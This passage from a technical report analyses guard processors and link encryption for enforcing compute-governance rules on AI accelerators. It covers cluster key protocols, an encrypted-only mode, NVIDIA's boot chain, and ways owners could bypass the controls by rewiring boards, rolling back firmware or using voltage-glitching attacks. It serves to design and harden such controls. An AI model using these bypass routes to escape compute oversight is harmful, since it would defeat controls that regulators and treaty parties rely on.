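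An inline guard could probably avoid this by presenting its own PCIe port to the accelerator and acting as the host's end of the link. A link stream would suit this arrangement. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, devices that expect this kind of direct connection fail to establish a secure link if someone inserts a switch between them. No source describes a guard processor that uses IDE this way, so this is an inference from how the standard works.

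The two designs could also be combined. A guard processor might sit inline on PCIe, where it could inspect the host's commands, and do no more than issue keys for NVLink, which is busier. It would control which accelerators exchange results over NVLink without reading the results. One weakness is that the guard processor could not check whether the receipts that flexHEG attaches to intermediate results belonged to the data that arrived.

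### The network-card guard

Petrie and Aarne like the network card partly because companies already use it for security. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, uses network cards to help isolate virtual machines, and Amazon fits its own cards in its NVL72 racks. Modern cards have programmable processors and encryption circuits that handle up to 800 gigabits a second, or 100 GB/s. The accelerator would not need to change. The main practical difficulty is that large cloud companies manage their networks with their own protocols and custom hardware, which would be costly to replace.

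A guard processor in this position does not cover NVLink traffic inside a server or rack. An owner could also bypass it by sending data out through an ordinary network card. The design therefore seems best suited to rules about training runs that need many racks, in places where inspectors can check that every network card has a guard processor.

### Encrypted cluster formation

Guard processors on different accelerators also need a way to give each other keys. Petrie and Aarne propose a seven-step protocol for this, called encrypted cluster formation. Suppose an owner has four accelerators, A, B, C and D, each with its own guard processor, and a governance body has approved only A, B and C for a training run.

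1. **Declare the network.** The owner lists which devices may need to send data to which. If all four are to exchange data, the list has 12 one-way connections.
2. **Find the destinations.** Each guard processor reads the list and picks out the devices it needs to send to. A's guard processor finds B, C and D.
3. **Get approval and public keys.** A's guard processor asks the governance body's system for permission to send to all three. The system returns a certificate that approves B and C, along with their public keys, and refuses D.
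4. **Create a session key.** A's guard processor generates a random AES-GCM key, K_A, and loads it into the circuit that encrypts A's outgoing data. B's and C's guard processors do the same with K_B and K_C.
5. **Send the session key.** A's guard processor encrypts one copy of K_A with B's public key and another with C's, and sends each copy to its destination.
6. **Decrypt and check.** B's guard processor recovers K_A and K_C with its private key. It can also check that A and C have approval to send to it.
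7. **Load the incoming keys.** B's guard processor loads K_A and K_C into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

A, B and C now each have all three session keys. D has none of them, so it cannot read what the others send. If D sends them data, they reject it, because none of them has loaded a key from D. The protocol does not stop D from working alone. To stop that, D's guard processor would also have to block its link to the host. Petrie and Aarne also do not say what happens if the governance system approves only some destinations. The example assumes that the system returns the keys of the destinations it approves.

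In another version of step 3, each guard processor looks up public keys in a local table, and nobody outside has to approve the cluster. The accelerator's manufacturer would normally provide the table, much as NVIDIA already does for checking attestations offline. For an international agreement, each party that monitors production could publish its own table, and outsiders could compare them. The version with a governance system gives regulators more control, because they could require owners to report every cluster before it starts work and could limit bandwidth or time.

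The published steps do not mention a signature on the session key in step 5. Without one, an attacker who knows B's public key could use it to encrypt a key of their own, send it to B and pretend that it came from A. A's guard processor would presumably have to sign the session key to prevent this.

Someone who records the traffic and the encrypted session keys, and later extracts B's private key, could also recover K_A and K_C and decrypt the recorded traffic. SPDM's Diffie–Hellman exchange avoids this if both sides use new secret numbers for each session and delete them afterwards.

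If encryption began inside the accelerator, steps 4 and 7 would load the keys into circuits there. The guard processor would have to send the keys over a channel the owner could not read, which would require some form of pairing.

### One key for each sender

The protocol gives each sender one session key, which all its receivers share. Petrie and Aarne chose this because accelerators often send the same data to many others, and a shared key lets the sender encrypt the data once and send everyone the same encrypted copy. If each pair of accelerators had its own key, a group of 72 that all communicate with one another would need 2,556 keys instead of 72, and a sender would have to encrypt a message to the whole group 71 times instead of once.

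A single key for the whole cluster would be simpler still, but then two accelerators might use the same nonce under the same key. With sender keys, only one device should encrypt with each key, so it can avoid repeating a nonce by keeping its own counter.

Sharing each sender's key with every receiver lets a compromised device do more damage. An attacker who breaks into C's guard processor and extracts K_A and K_B can read everything A sends to B. They can also forge messages to B that appear to come from A, because an AES-GCM tag shows only that the sender had the key, and every receiver has it. With pair keys, breaking into C would expose only C's own traffic.

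Forgery could also undermine the cap on computation. Even if A's guard processor signed its receipts with its private key, the attacker might attach a genuine receipt to a different result. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the result as well as the count.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent. Receivers could then detect forged messages, but only after accepting them, and an attacker could still read the traffic. If signatures came once a second, an accelerator could receive hundreds of gigabytes between them at NVLink speeds. Petrie and Aarne also warn that the scheme would have to handle dropped packets, since a missing packet would change the hash.

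### Estimating the encryption effort

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's capacity, based on a rough count of 75 operations per byte. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, and they assume four operations per byte in each, which makes 56. They round this to 50 and add another 50% for authentication, which gives 75. On the same basis, encrypting all traffic to HBM would take about 11% of capacity.

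The printed calculation for PCIe uses the HBM bandwidth, 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes a second, which would give 11% again. The stated result of 0.5% seems to be correct despite this misprint, because it fits PCIe's bandwidth of 128 × 10⁹ bytes a second.

The interim report had also estimated about 3% for NVLink, assuming 60 operations per byte and no authentication. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates count AES as ordinary arithmetic operations. Dedicated circuits might need a smaller share of the chip.

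The estimate covers the encryption at one end of a link. An inline guard has to decrypt and re-encrypt every byte, so on NVLink it would need about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 7% of an H100's capacity. That is a lot for a chip meant to be small and easy to audit. A key issuer would avoid this work because the accelerators would do all the encryption.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock unable to keep up with the traffic could authenticate a pseudorandom sample of it. The interim report considered a similar scheme that used random challenges, but warned that it would be more complex and more vulnerable to unexpected attacks.

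### Graphcore's Trusted Extensions

The nearest precedent for a key issuer is a prototype from Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which add confidential computing to Graphcore's accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The development board, from 2020, had two IPUs and a separate security chip called the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU). The CCU, an ordinary microcontroller with custom firmware, generated and stored the secret behind the board's identity and signed attestation reports.

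Vaswani and colleagues wanted to let several parties train a model together on a server that none of them trusted. At the start of a job, the CCU wipes the IPU's memory and switches the IPU into a trusted mode, in which the host cannot access its memory or change its settings. The CCU then signs a report on the IPU's configuration and the planned job. Each party checks the report and sends the CCU the keys to its own encrypted data, using a Diffie–Hellman exchange to protect those keys.

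The CCU loads these keys into encryption circuits on the IPU. The circuits decrypt data that the IPU fetches from the host's memory over PCIe and encrypt the results it sends out. The bulk data never pass through the CCU. The CCU can load different keys at planned points during the job, and when the job ends it disables all of them and wipes the IPU's memory again. If the host requests the wrong keys, decryption fails and the job stops without leaking data.

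The CCU therefore handled keys roughly as a key issuer would, but the encryption protected the customers' data, not the link. The customers encrypted their data on their own computers, and the host stored and forwarded data that it could not read. The circuits let unencrypted packets through unchanged unless someone had marked them for encryption. The IPU also had a normal mode without these protections, and the CCU had no rules to enforce against the owner, who could leave trusted mode off.

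Vaswani and colleagues tested the system by training three sizes of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on one IPU. The largest took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, an increase of 3%. The smallest took 58% longer, but almost all the extra time was spent setting up and closing the protected session. Encryption during training accounted for only 4% of the overhead, so the percentage slowdown should be small for long training runs. In its protected mode, the IPU was 13 to 17 times faster than a server CPU with AMD's memory protection.

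The additions took up less than 1% of the chip's area. They included four encryption circuits, each handling 16 GB/s, which together matched the speed of the IPU's PCIe connection in both directions. Encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 56 such circuits. The prototype did not test encryption on links like NVLink, because the links between IPUs were unencrypted and the software supported only one IPU.

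The board also had a serious weakness, because the CCU sent keys to the IPU through another microcontroller, over wires that an attacker with physical access could read. Vaswani and colleagues proposed moving the CCU onto the IPU chip in later generations, but a guard processor moved onto the accelerator chip would no longer be a separate chip that outsiders can audit. To stay separate, it would have to encrypt the keys before sending them to the accelerator, which would need its own secret to decrypt them.

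### Missing pieces for PCIe and NVLink

No public design yet appears to combine an external key holder with both PCIe IDE and NVLink encryption. For PCIe, a designer could at least start from a published standard and some open-source code. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, for example, documents a firmware interface for loading keys into a chosen port and stream.

NVIDIA would still have to change its accelerators so that a separate chip on the board could take over the CPU's part in setting up the keys. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the accelerators' confidential mode cannot work without a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

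NVLink is the larger gap. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could find no public details of how Blackwell would encrypt it. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, points out that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode the traffic. Outside designers would have the same difficulty, and would need NVIDIA's help to build a guard processor that supplies NVLink keys or inspects the traffic.

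## Does encryption make rewiring useless?

An owner who rewires a board wants the accelerator to take work directly from the host and return the results, with no guard processor in between. Link encryption prevents this only if several conditions hold together. Petrie and colleagues raised the idea of pairing in a footnote, but no published source appears to set out the full argument. The version here is an inference from how encrypted links work:

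1. The accelerator accepts no work and releases no data over an unencrypted link, a state called encrypted-only mode.
2. It accepts session keys only from its own guard processor, or from one of an approved set.
3. Nobody can extract or copy the secrets in either chip.
4. No other interface gives useful access to the accelerator.
5. The owner cannot get the guard processor to issue keys for traffic that its rules do not cover.

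If all five hold, an owner who reroutes the wires can read only encrypted data and cannot send anything the accelerator will accept.

Suppose the owner removes the guard processor and wires the host straight to the accelerator. The accelerator ignores the host's unencrypted commands (condition 1) and rejects any session key that did not come from the guard processor (2). To pass as the guard processor, the host would need a secret stored inside that chip, which nobody can extract (3). The maintenance ports are too limited to help (4). If the owner then reinstalls the guard processor and requests a key for unapproved work, the guard processor does not issue one (5).

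### What fails without each condition

Without encrypted-only mode, the owner does not need a key, because the accelerator works over unencrypted links, as an H100 does today when its owner leaves confidential mode off. The owner only has to rework each board.

Without pairing, the owner can leave encryption on and control both ends of it by having a substitute chip, or software on the host, complete the key exchange in place of the guard processor. The encryption still works, but it now protects the owner's traffic from everyone else.

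If secrets can leak, the damage depends on which one the owner gets. A session key opens one link until the chips replace that key. A guard processor's identity key lets a substitute pose as that guard processor. If each accelerator accepts only one guard processor, this unlocks one accelerator. If 10,000 accelerators all accept any guard processor from an approved set, a single stolen key could unlock all of them. If the guard processor encrypts session keys with the accelerator's public key before sending them, an owner with the matching private key could decrypt each one on its way to the accelerator.

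Another interface could be too slow for training but still fast enough to run a finished model. Suppose a debugging port can start programs and carries 1 MB/s. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 GB, so loading it through the port takes about 19 hours. Training across many accelerators would be far too slow at this speed because they have to exchange data constantly. But a loaded model needs only a few bytes in and out for each word of text, so the owner could run it at close to full speed.

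Mistakes by the guard processor could be the easiest to exploit on a large scale because the attacker doesn't have to rework any boards. Petrie and Aarne's list of attacks includes exploiting firmware flaws, making a forbidden workload look like a permitted one, and stealing the keys that authorise devices. Each could lead a genuine guard processor to issue valid session keys for work it should have blocked. An owner who found a firmware flaw could use it on every board with the same firmware.

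### The owner controls the host

Encryption normally protects two parties who both want to keep an outsider out. If they detect interference, either one can stop communicating.

Research on confidential computing relies on this. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who may tamper with their controller, the accelerator and the connection between them, but trust the customer's protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues consider an attacker who can replace the accelerator's firmware, or unplug the accelerator and assign it to someone else. They also trust the virtual machine, which has full control over the accelerator's configuration and can withhold the customer's data if the accelerator fails its checks.

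A guard processor has to defend against the owner, who also runs the host. An owner who rewires the board can program the host to keep running, accept any certificate, skip any check and hand over any key that its software can read. Only the accelerator and the guard processor can be relied on to stop when the board is rewired, so they need to share a secret that the host does not have.

An inline guard can meet this requirement because it splits the connection into two links. The owner can know the key for the link between the host and the guard, since everything on that link still has to pass inspection. The key for the link between the guard and the accelerator has to stay secret.

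A key issuer cannot split a PCIe connection in this way, because the host's end also needs the session key. A CPU might store the key in its root port, where software cannot read it, but the owner's software would still control what the root port encrypts and sends. A key issuer is better suited to links between accelerators, where both ends could hide the key from the owner.

### Four kinds of board rework

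The table shows what would happen in four cases under each placement of the key holder. The inline guard and key issuer entries are for an accelerator that uses encrypted-only mode and pairing, assuming that the secrets are safe and no other interface is useful. The network-card guard entries are for an unmodified accelerator, since that design's main attraction is that the accelerator doesn't have to change. The outcomes are inferences, because nobody has published tests of such a system.

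| What the owner does | Inline guard | Key issuer | Network-card guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the guard processor | The accelerator stops working | Current sessions continue until their keys expire or the power goes off, and no new ones start | The accelerator works normally with an ordinary network card |
| Routes wires around it | The host receives data that it cannot decrypt | The data already bypass the guard processor, but chips without keys cannot join | Data leave through another card or over NVLink |
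| Keeps it for the key exchange but diverts the data | The diverted data stay encrypted | The host can send any work over an approved link | The guard processor inspects only what the owner sends through it |
| Moves the accelerator to another board | The accelerator works only with a guard processor it accepts | The accelerator needs new keys from a guard processor it accepts | The accelerator works normally |

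In the key-issuer design, the data never pass through the guard processor, so removing it has a delayed effect. The owner could remove it during a session and keep using the keys already in place. The removal would affect that session only if the keys expired.

Diverting the data is a harder test of the designs. With an inline guard, the owner could let the guard processor and the accelerator authenticate each other, then switch the accelerator's wires to the host. But only those two chips would have the session key, and if the owner replayed recorded packets, the packet counts would not match. The accelerator therefore accepts only packets that the guard processor has inspected and sent. The owner would have to disguise forbidden work as permitted work, which encryption cannot prevent.

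If the key issuer is on PCIe, the owner can get around it without moving a wire. The guard processor might approve a link for a small job, and the host could then send a much larger one. The session key would still be valid and the two chips would still be the approved ones, but nothing would inspect the traffic. The argument fails at condition 5 because the guard processor has issued a key for traffic that it does not govern.

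One repair would be to tie each session key to approved work. The guard processor could send a hash of the permitted program along with the key, and the accelerator would run only that program. Graphcore's prototype did something similar for its customers, who checked a signed report on the planned job before releasing the keys to their data. In a governance design, however, the guard processor would have to rely on the accelerator to enforce the rule.

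Key issuing gives more protection on links between accelerators. If the guard processors give keys to accelerators A and B but not to D, the owner gains nothing by rewiring A's NVLink connection to D. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner might secretly add bridge devices to join clusters that are supposed to be separate. The host could act as such a bridge by collecting A's results over PCIe and forwarding them to D. On an H100, this would take about seven times as long as using NVLink, which might still be fast enough for some work. An inline guard on PCIe could block the transfer, which is a strong reason to use one alongside key issuing for NVLink.

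When an accelerator is paired with a guard processor, its owner gains little by moving it to another board. If the guard processor moves too, the same rules apply there. An accelerator that accepts any guard processor from an approved set works on any board that has one, which makes repairs easier.

### TrustGuard's physical gap

TrustGuard, a design from Princeton University, also places a small checking chip between a powerful processor and the outside world, but it relies on a protected physical gap instead of encryption. Ghosh (2017) presented it in *TrustGuard* as a way to contain processors that might have bugs or hidden backdoors. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version.

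The checking chip, called the Sentry, is the only link between the computer and its external connections. The processor runs a program and sends the Sentry a record of what it did, and the Sentry repeats the calculations. The processor can run unsigned software, but the Sentry releases only output that results from correctly executing signed software.

Checking can be faster than the original work because the Sentry already has the processor's results. Suppose a program adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the result by 4. The processor has to do these steps in order, and it reports 5 and 20. The Sentry can check 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 × 4 = 20 at the same time. If the processor had reported 6 and 24, the multiplication would pass but the addition would fail, and the Sentry would block the output. In Ghosh's simulations, a Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed reduced performance by an average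 of 8.5%. The Sentry can also be simple. Zhang and colleagues built theirs with less than half the code of a basic processor.

TrustGuard has no defence against rewiring. Ghosh assumes that the board is built in a trusted location, so that no hidden connection crosses the gap, and that attackers cannot physically reach the Sentry or the gap. These assumptions are reasonable when the attacker is a dishonest chip designer or factory and the owner wants the protection, but they fail when the owner is the attacker.

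Encrypting the connection would not solve this under TrustGuard's assumptions. The Sentry is there because the processor may be malicious, and a malicious processor could reveal its key or send its results unencrypted. Link encryption would therefore replace TrustGuard's trust in the gap with trust in the processor.

If other accelerators' guard processors rejected all data that another guard processor had not authenticated, a rewired accelerator could not join their cluster, even if it could send unencrypted data. It could still work with other rewired accelerators, so this restriction would be a serious obstacle for a company that secretly rewired a few boards but a smaller one for a state that openly rewired thousands.

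TrustGuard also checks much more than a guard processor could. The Sentry repeats every instruction from a single-core processor. Petrie and Aarne would like a guard processor to be able to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, a block of arithmetic circuits. A Blackwell accelerator has 192 of these blocks, so such a guard processor could check only a sample of the accelerator's calculations.

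### What a secure enclosure still adds

Designers have used enclosures to protect the traffic of accelerators that could not encrypt it themselves. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019) put a security controller and several unmodified accelerators in one tamper-resistant box. The controller encrypts traffic leaving the box, and the box physically protects the traffic inside. Their prototype reduced throughput by about 12% when running neural networks and 10% when training them.

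A later design uses encryption for some chips and an enclosure for others. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, point out that someone with physical access could bypass their security controller by connecting unprotected devices directly to each other. They encrypt the channels between chips that can protect their own keys. The other accelerators share a container with the controller, where sensors detect pressure and vibration. If the sensors detect tampering, the system resets the controller and the protected chips to prevent leaks.

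The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) explains why controlling the route to an accelerator is not enough. An attacker with special hardware can inject packets into exposed PCIe wires, and some designs have no secure hardware for storing keys.

If the accelerator can encrypt its traffic and keep its keys safe, the enclosure no longer has to protect the wires. The guard processor and the accelerator could have separate enclosures, and technicians could replace a cable or fan without opening either one. Large enclosures would also carry less risk. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who defeats one enclosure gets access to all the accelerators inside it. With encrypted links, that attacker would find only encrypted traffic on the wires between the chips.

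If the links were encrypted, the chips themselves would become the main target. Petrie and Aarne think tampering with circuits on a chip would probably require advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild microscopic connections. An attacker might also use fine probes or lasers to read a key while the chip is using it. An enclosure makes it harder to get such tools into position.

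A tamper-responsive enclosure can also permanently disable the accelerator after a failed tampering attempt. Encryption alone only stops a rewired accelerator from working and leaves it intact, so its owner can keep looking for a way around the encryption for years.

Encrypting the external links does not protect data in the accelerator's memory, so that data needs protection too. The survey mentions cold boot attacks, in which someone cools memory chips so they keep their contents through a reset, then reads them out. Such an attack would not let an owner run a rewired accelerator, but it might expose model weights that the rules require to stay encrypted.

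An enclosure also gives inspectors evidence, because a broken seal would be visible even after the owner had removed the guard processor. The processor could record failed attempts to connect, but only until it was removed.

The two protections could also reinforce each other. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a physically unclonable function, which generates a secret key from tiny physical differences in a material, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes those properties and destroys the key. This disables the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a determined attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every accelerator, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

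A better use for the enclosure's key might be to protect the secret that pairs an accelerator with its guard processor. Each pair would have a different secret, so leaking one would not expose the others. This proposal is an inference, and the design would still have weaknesses. For example, generating the enclosure's key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

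A state that openly left a treaty could probably learn to open the enclosures. If the enclosures were the only protection, its engineers could then rewire the boards inside. With working link encryption, they would also have to extract a secret from a chip or alter its circuits, and repeat this for every accelerator unless they found a secret or flaw that many accelerators shared.

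## The accelerator must refuse unencrypted links

If an owner rewires the board to bypass the guard processor, the host can send unencrypted commands directly to the accelerator. The guard processor can't block those commands, so the accelerator will carry them out unless something inside it rejects them. The guard processor's keys are therefore effective only if the accelerator refuses unencrypted commands.

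### What encrypted-only mode has to check

Even in encrypted-only mode, an accelerator must accept some unencrypted traffic. A PCIe device has to identify itself before anyone can set up a key, and the first SPDM messages are unencrypted too. NVIDIA's accelerators also fetch some of their firmware from ordinary host memory at start-up. The mode therefore needs a short, fixed list of exceptions: identification and link set-up, the key exchange, signed firmware, and resets. None of these exceptions should let the host start a program or read the accelerator's memory.

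No published standard appears to define such a mode. The following sequence is an inference from how existing secure chips start up:

1. **Power-on.** Fixed circuits hold every data port closed, including PCIe and NVLink, without waiting for an instruction.
2. **Reading the rule.** Code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture, checks whether this chip must use encrypted-only mode. If the answer is missing or inconsistent, the chip assumes that it must.
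3. **Checking the firmware.** The ROM code checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware and rejects versions that are too old. Each piece then checks the next. If a check fails, start-up stops with the ports still closed.
4. **Authenticating the key holder.** The firmware runs the key exchange and checks that the other chip is an approved guard processor. If it is not, the firmware discards the session.
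5. **Opening a port.** The firmware loads the session key into one port's encryption circuits, which then let through only packets with a valid authentication tag.
6. **Running.** The circuits drop any other packet. When the session ends they close the port, and the accelerator wipes its keys and memory before starting another.

The ports need to start closed so that an attacker who makes the chip skip a step usually gains nothing, because the chip needed that step to open a port. If the ports started open and firmware had to close them, skipping the closing step would leave them open.

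### An optional mode on current chips

NVIDIA's confidential mode already refuses most unencrypted access. Gu and colleagues tested this on the H100 by reading its 16 MB window of control registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02% with it on, and almost all the rest returned zero. That still left 1,042 readable locations. NVIDIA has not published what they all do, and a design for governance would have to account for every one.

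The larger gap is that the owner can turn confidential mode off. NVIDIA describes running the H100 with the mode off as standard operation. Gu and colleagues explain that a memory chip attached to the accelerator can store the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* lists confidential mode among the "knobs" that software can change without a firmware update.

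Changing an accelerator's confidential computing mode is a routine task in a data centre. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* tells administrators to edit a label on a server, after which NVIDIA's software changes the mode and resets the accelerator. The instructions cover both Hopper and Blackwell. The reset protects a cloud customer by clearing keys and data, but an owner who wants to escape the rules has to wait only a minute or two for it to finish.

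A cloud customer may not have the same freedom. In *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, Moon (2025) reports getting a permissions error when trying to turn the mode off on an H100 rented from Microsoft. A provider can impose this restriction because it controls the machine, but an owner who runs the machine doesn't face it.

Leaving the mode on permanently would slow the accelerators modestly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same server of eight B200 accelerators with and without confidential computing. With it on, finished models ran 1 to 3% slower on well-configured software, but could run 30 to 40% slower on unmodified software. Training on all eight accelerators was 10 to 13% slower because the traffic between them was encrypted. Large training runs, which many of the proposed rules concern, would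 therefore slow down more than most other work.

### A setting, signed firmware or a fuse

Making the refusal permanent means moving the rule somewhere the owner cannot change it. There are three main candidates:

| Place for the rule | Who could remove it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Software setting | The owner | Change the setting and reset the accelerator |
| Signed firmware | Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key, and possibly the owner | Sign a version without the rule, or load an older version |
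| Permanent fuse | Nobody, if it works as intended | Disturb the circuit that reads the fuse, or physically alter the chip |

With signed firmware, the manufacturer would release a version that ignores the "off" setting. The owner could not edit it without invalidating the signature, but could try to load an earlier release. Suppose version 10 is the first to ignore the setting. Version 9 still has a valid signature, and copies remain in old driver packages. The chip therefore needs rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a minimum version number held in secure memory.

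Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential mode should resist. A cloud customer can also check the firmware version in the attestation report and withhold data from an outdated accelerator. An owner running its own work on the accelerator has no reason to withhold data, so the chip itself has to reject old firmware.

A fuse is a tiny element on the chip that the manufacturer can change once, to record a permanent 0 or 1. Chip makers already use fuses to set security rules. In NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for cars, for example, fuses determine which signature scheme the chip uses at start-up. A fuse for encrypted-only mode would survive every firmware update, but the manufacturer could not correct a mistake in the rule. The manufacturer would also have to set the fuse before the accelerator left a controlled supply chain, since the accelerator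 would work normally without it. A later section covers chips already in use.

NVIDIA might resist such a fuse. Its post *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea". The post warns particularly about secret controls, and a published rule would not be secret. But a guard processor could stop the accelerator by withholding keys, so NVIDIA could reasonably call the fuse and the processor together a kill switch.

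### Where a refusal rule could sit in NVIDIA's boot chain

When an NVIDIA accelerator starts up, a series of small processors check one another's firmware. The later checks depend on the first component in the series, called the root of trust. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, the rough order on the H100 is an external root-of-trust chip (if the board has one), then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

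The external chip is Microchip's CEC1736 microcontroller. It controls the flash memory that stores the accelerator's firmware, authenticates updates to it, and loads the FSP's firmware. It can also attest to its own state and the flash contents. Its reported job is to check firmware, which distinguishes it from a guard processor, although both are separate security chips beside the accelerator. Neither the forum thread nor Gu and colleagues report that it holds link keys. If this chip enforced the rule against unencrypted links, an owner could probably bypass the rule by replacing the chip with one that supplied the same signed firmware.

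The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is on the accelerator die. It starts from ROM at power-on, independently of the host, and the ROM authenticates the FSP's firmware again. NVIDIA's driver then sends the FSP the location, hash and signature of the GSP's first firmware, called the FMC. The FSP verifies and starts the FMC, which verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware. In confidential mode, the driver and the GSP set up their SPDM session before the main firmware starts, and encrypted-only mode would need the same order.

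SEC2's role is less clear. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk described the FSP as setting up confidential mode, while NVIDIA's patents described SEC2 as doing so. According to the Linux documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. A cloud customer can ignore the difference because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but the designer of a refusal rule has to account for it, since the rule must hold on every path through start-up.

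The table shows where a rule could go. The last column is inference.

| Component | Present job | What a refusal rule there could do |
|---|---|---|
| External chip | Authenticates FSP firmware and controls the flash | Withhold firmware unless encrypted-only mode is on, until the owner replaces the chip |
| FSP ROM | Authenticates FSP firmware again | Read a fuse and keep the ports closed. Nobody could update this code |
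| FSP firmware | Provides access to settings and verifies the FMC | Ignore any request to turn the mode off, unless a signed update changed this |
| GSP's first firmware | Verifies and loads the main firmware | Wait for a guard processor to complete the key exchange, unless a signed update changed this |
| SEC2 | Decrypts and verifies data sent to it, and apparently sets up protected memory | Keep protected memory closed until the links have keys |

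The strongest arrangement would probably combine two of these. A fuse and fixed circuits would keep the ports closed, and the GSP's firmware would handle the key exchange, which is more complicated and more likely to need updates.

A designer could also reuse confidential mode's final check, which prevents the accelerator from running CUDA programs until the user has checked its attestation report and set the accelerator to "ready". The owner's software can currently give that signal, but in encrypted-only mode the accelerator would accept it only from an approved guard processor.

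### What this design has to trust

Unlike flexHEG's interlock, encrypted-only mode relies on several things inside the accelerator or under its manufacturer's control:

- **The signing key.** Anyone who has it can produce firmware that accepts unencrypted work. A thief could use the key, or a government could order the manufacturer to. A fuse and fixed circuits would limit the damage, but malicious firmware could still accept a false guard processor. Requiring a second signature from another organisation would make this harder.
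- **Closed firmware.** Gu and colleagues had to infer what NVIDIA's processors do from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. Outsiders who cannot read the firmware cannot rule out a hidden way to turn the refusal off.
- **Rollback protection.** A single old version that ignores the rule could unlock every accelerator that still accepts it.
- **Resistance to fault injection.** The chip has to make the right decision even when the owner is disturbing its power supply.

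Whether there is still any point in a separate guard processor after this much trust is a question for a later section.

### Fault injection against secure boot

Chips work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and temperature. In fault injection, an attacker briefly pushes a chip outside those limits to cause an error at a useful moment. An error during a signature check may let the chip run firmware that the manufacturer never signed. Petrie and Aarne describe fault injection as the most common physical attack on secure boot. It can work even when the signing key is safe and the code has no bugs.

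*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that defeated the boot security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a 2016 processor for cars and other embedded systems, using physical access and cheap equipment. The chip contained a bootloader for factory tests, which fuses disabled in finished products. By disturbing the chip's supply voltage, the researchers re-enabled the bootloader and extracted keys for decrypting later boot stages. A fuse is therefore unreliable if an attacker can disrupt whatever reads it. NVIDIA reproduced the attack and said that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

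*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) reports a similar attack on the security processor in three generations of AMD server CPUs, using equipment that cost less than $50. The processor's ROM accepted a public key chosen by the attackers, so the processor ran their firmware. AMD's newest scheme tied each chip's attestation key to its firmware version, so that an update would make a stolen key useless. But the researchers extracted the secret from which these keys are derived, and could derive a valid key for any version. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

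In 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke a more heavily defended chip, the one in Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console from 2013. Microsoft designed the chip's boot ROM to withstand repeated faults. Its defences included random delays, redundant checks and purpose-built hardware, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that Gaasedelen needed two faults in the same start-up. After millions of trial runs to find the right conditions, each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked about once in 10,000 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relays Gaasedelen's view that nobody can patch the flaw, because the ROM is part of the silicon.

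One of the two faults made the Xbox skip the step that turns on memory protection. Ports closed by default should prevent this kind of failure. The case also shows the limits of redundancy, since an attacker can restart a chip automatically until an unlikely combination of faults occurs. An accelerator could count failed start-ups and disable itself after too many, but ordinary hardware faults might then destroy some legitimate accelerators.

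Finding suitable conditions may also be getting easier. *GlitchLab* (September 2026) describes an automated search for voltage faults in embedded devices. The search needs no source code, debug access or earlier map of the device's weak points.

None of these attacks was on a data-centre accelerator, and Hopper and Blackwell may have better defences. Petrie and Aarne mention repeating important steps to reveal inconsistencies, and an enclosure could add sensors for voltage disturbances. An attacker would also have to repeat the fault on every accelerator, probably after each reset, but Bittner and colleagues warn that a small implant on the board could do this whenever necessary. A company hiding a few rewired boards might find implants too conspicuous, but a state that had openly left a treaty could fit them in large numbers.

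### Is the rule small enough to verify?

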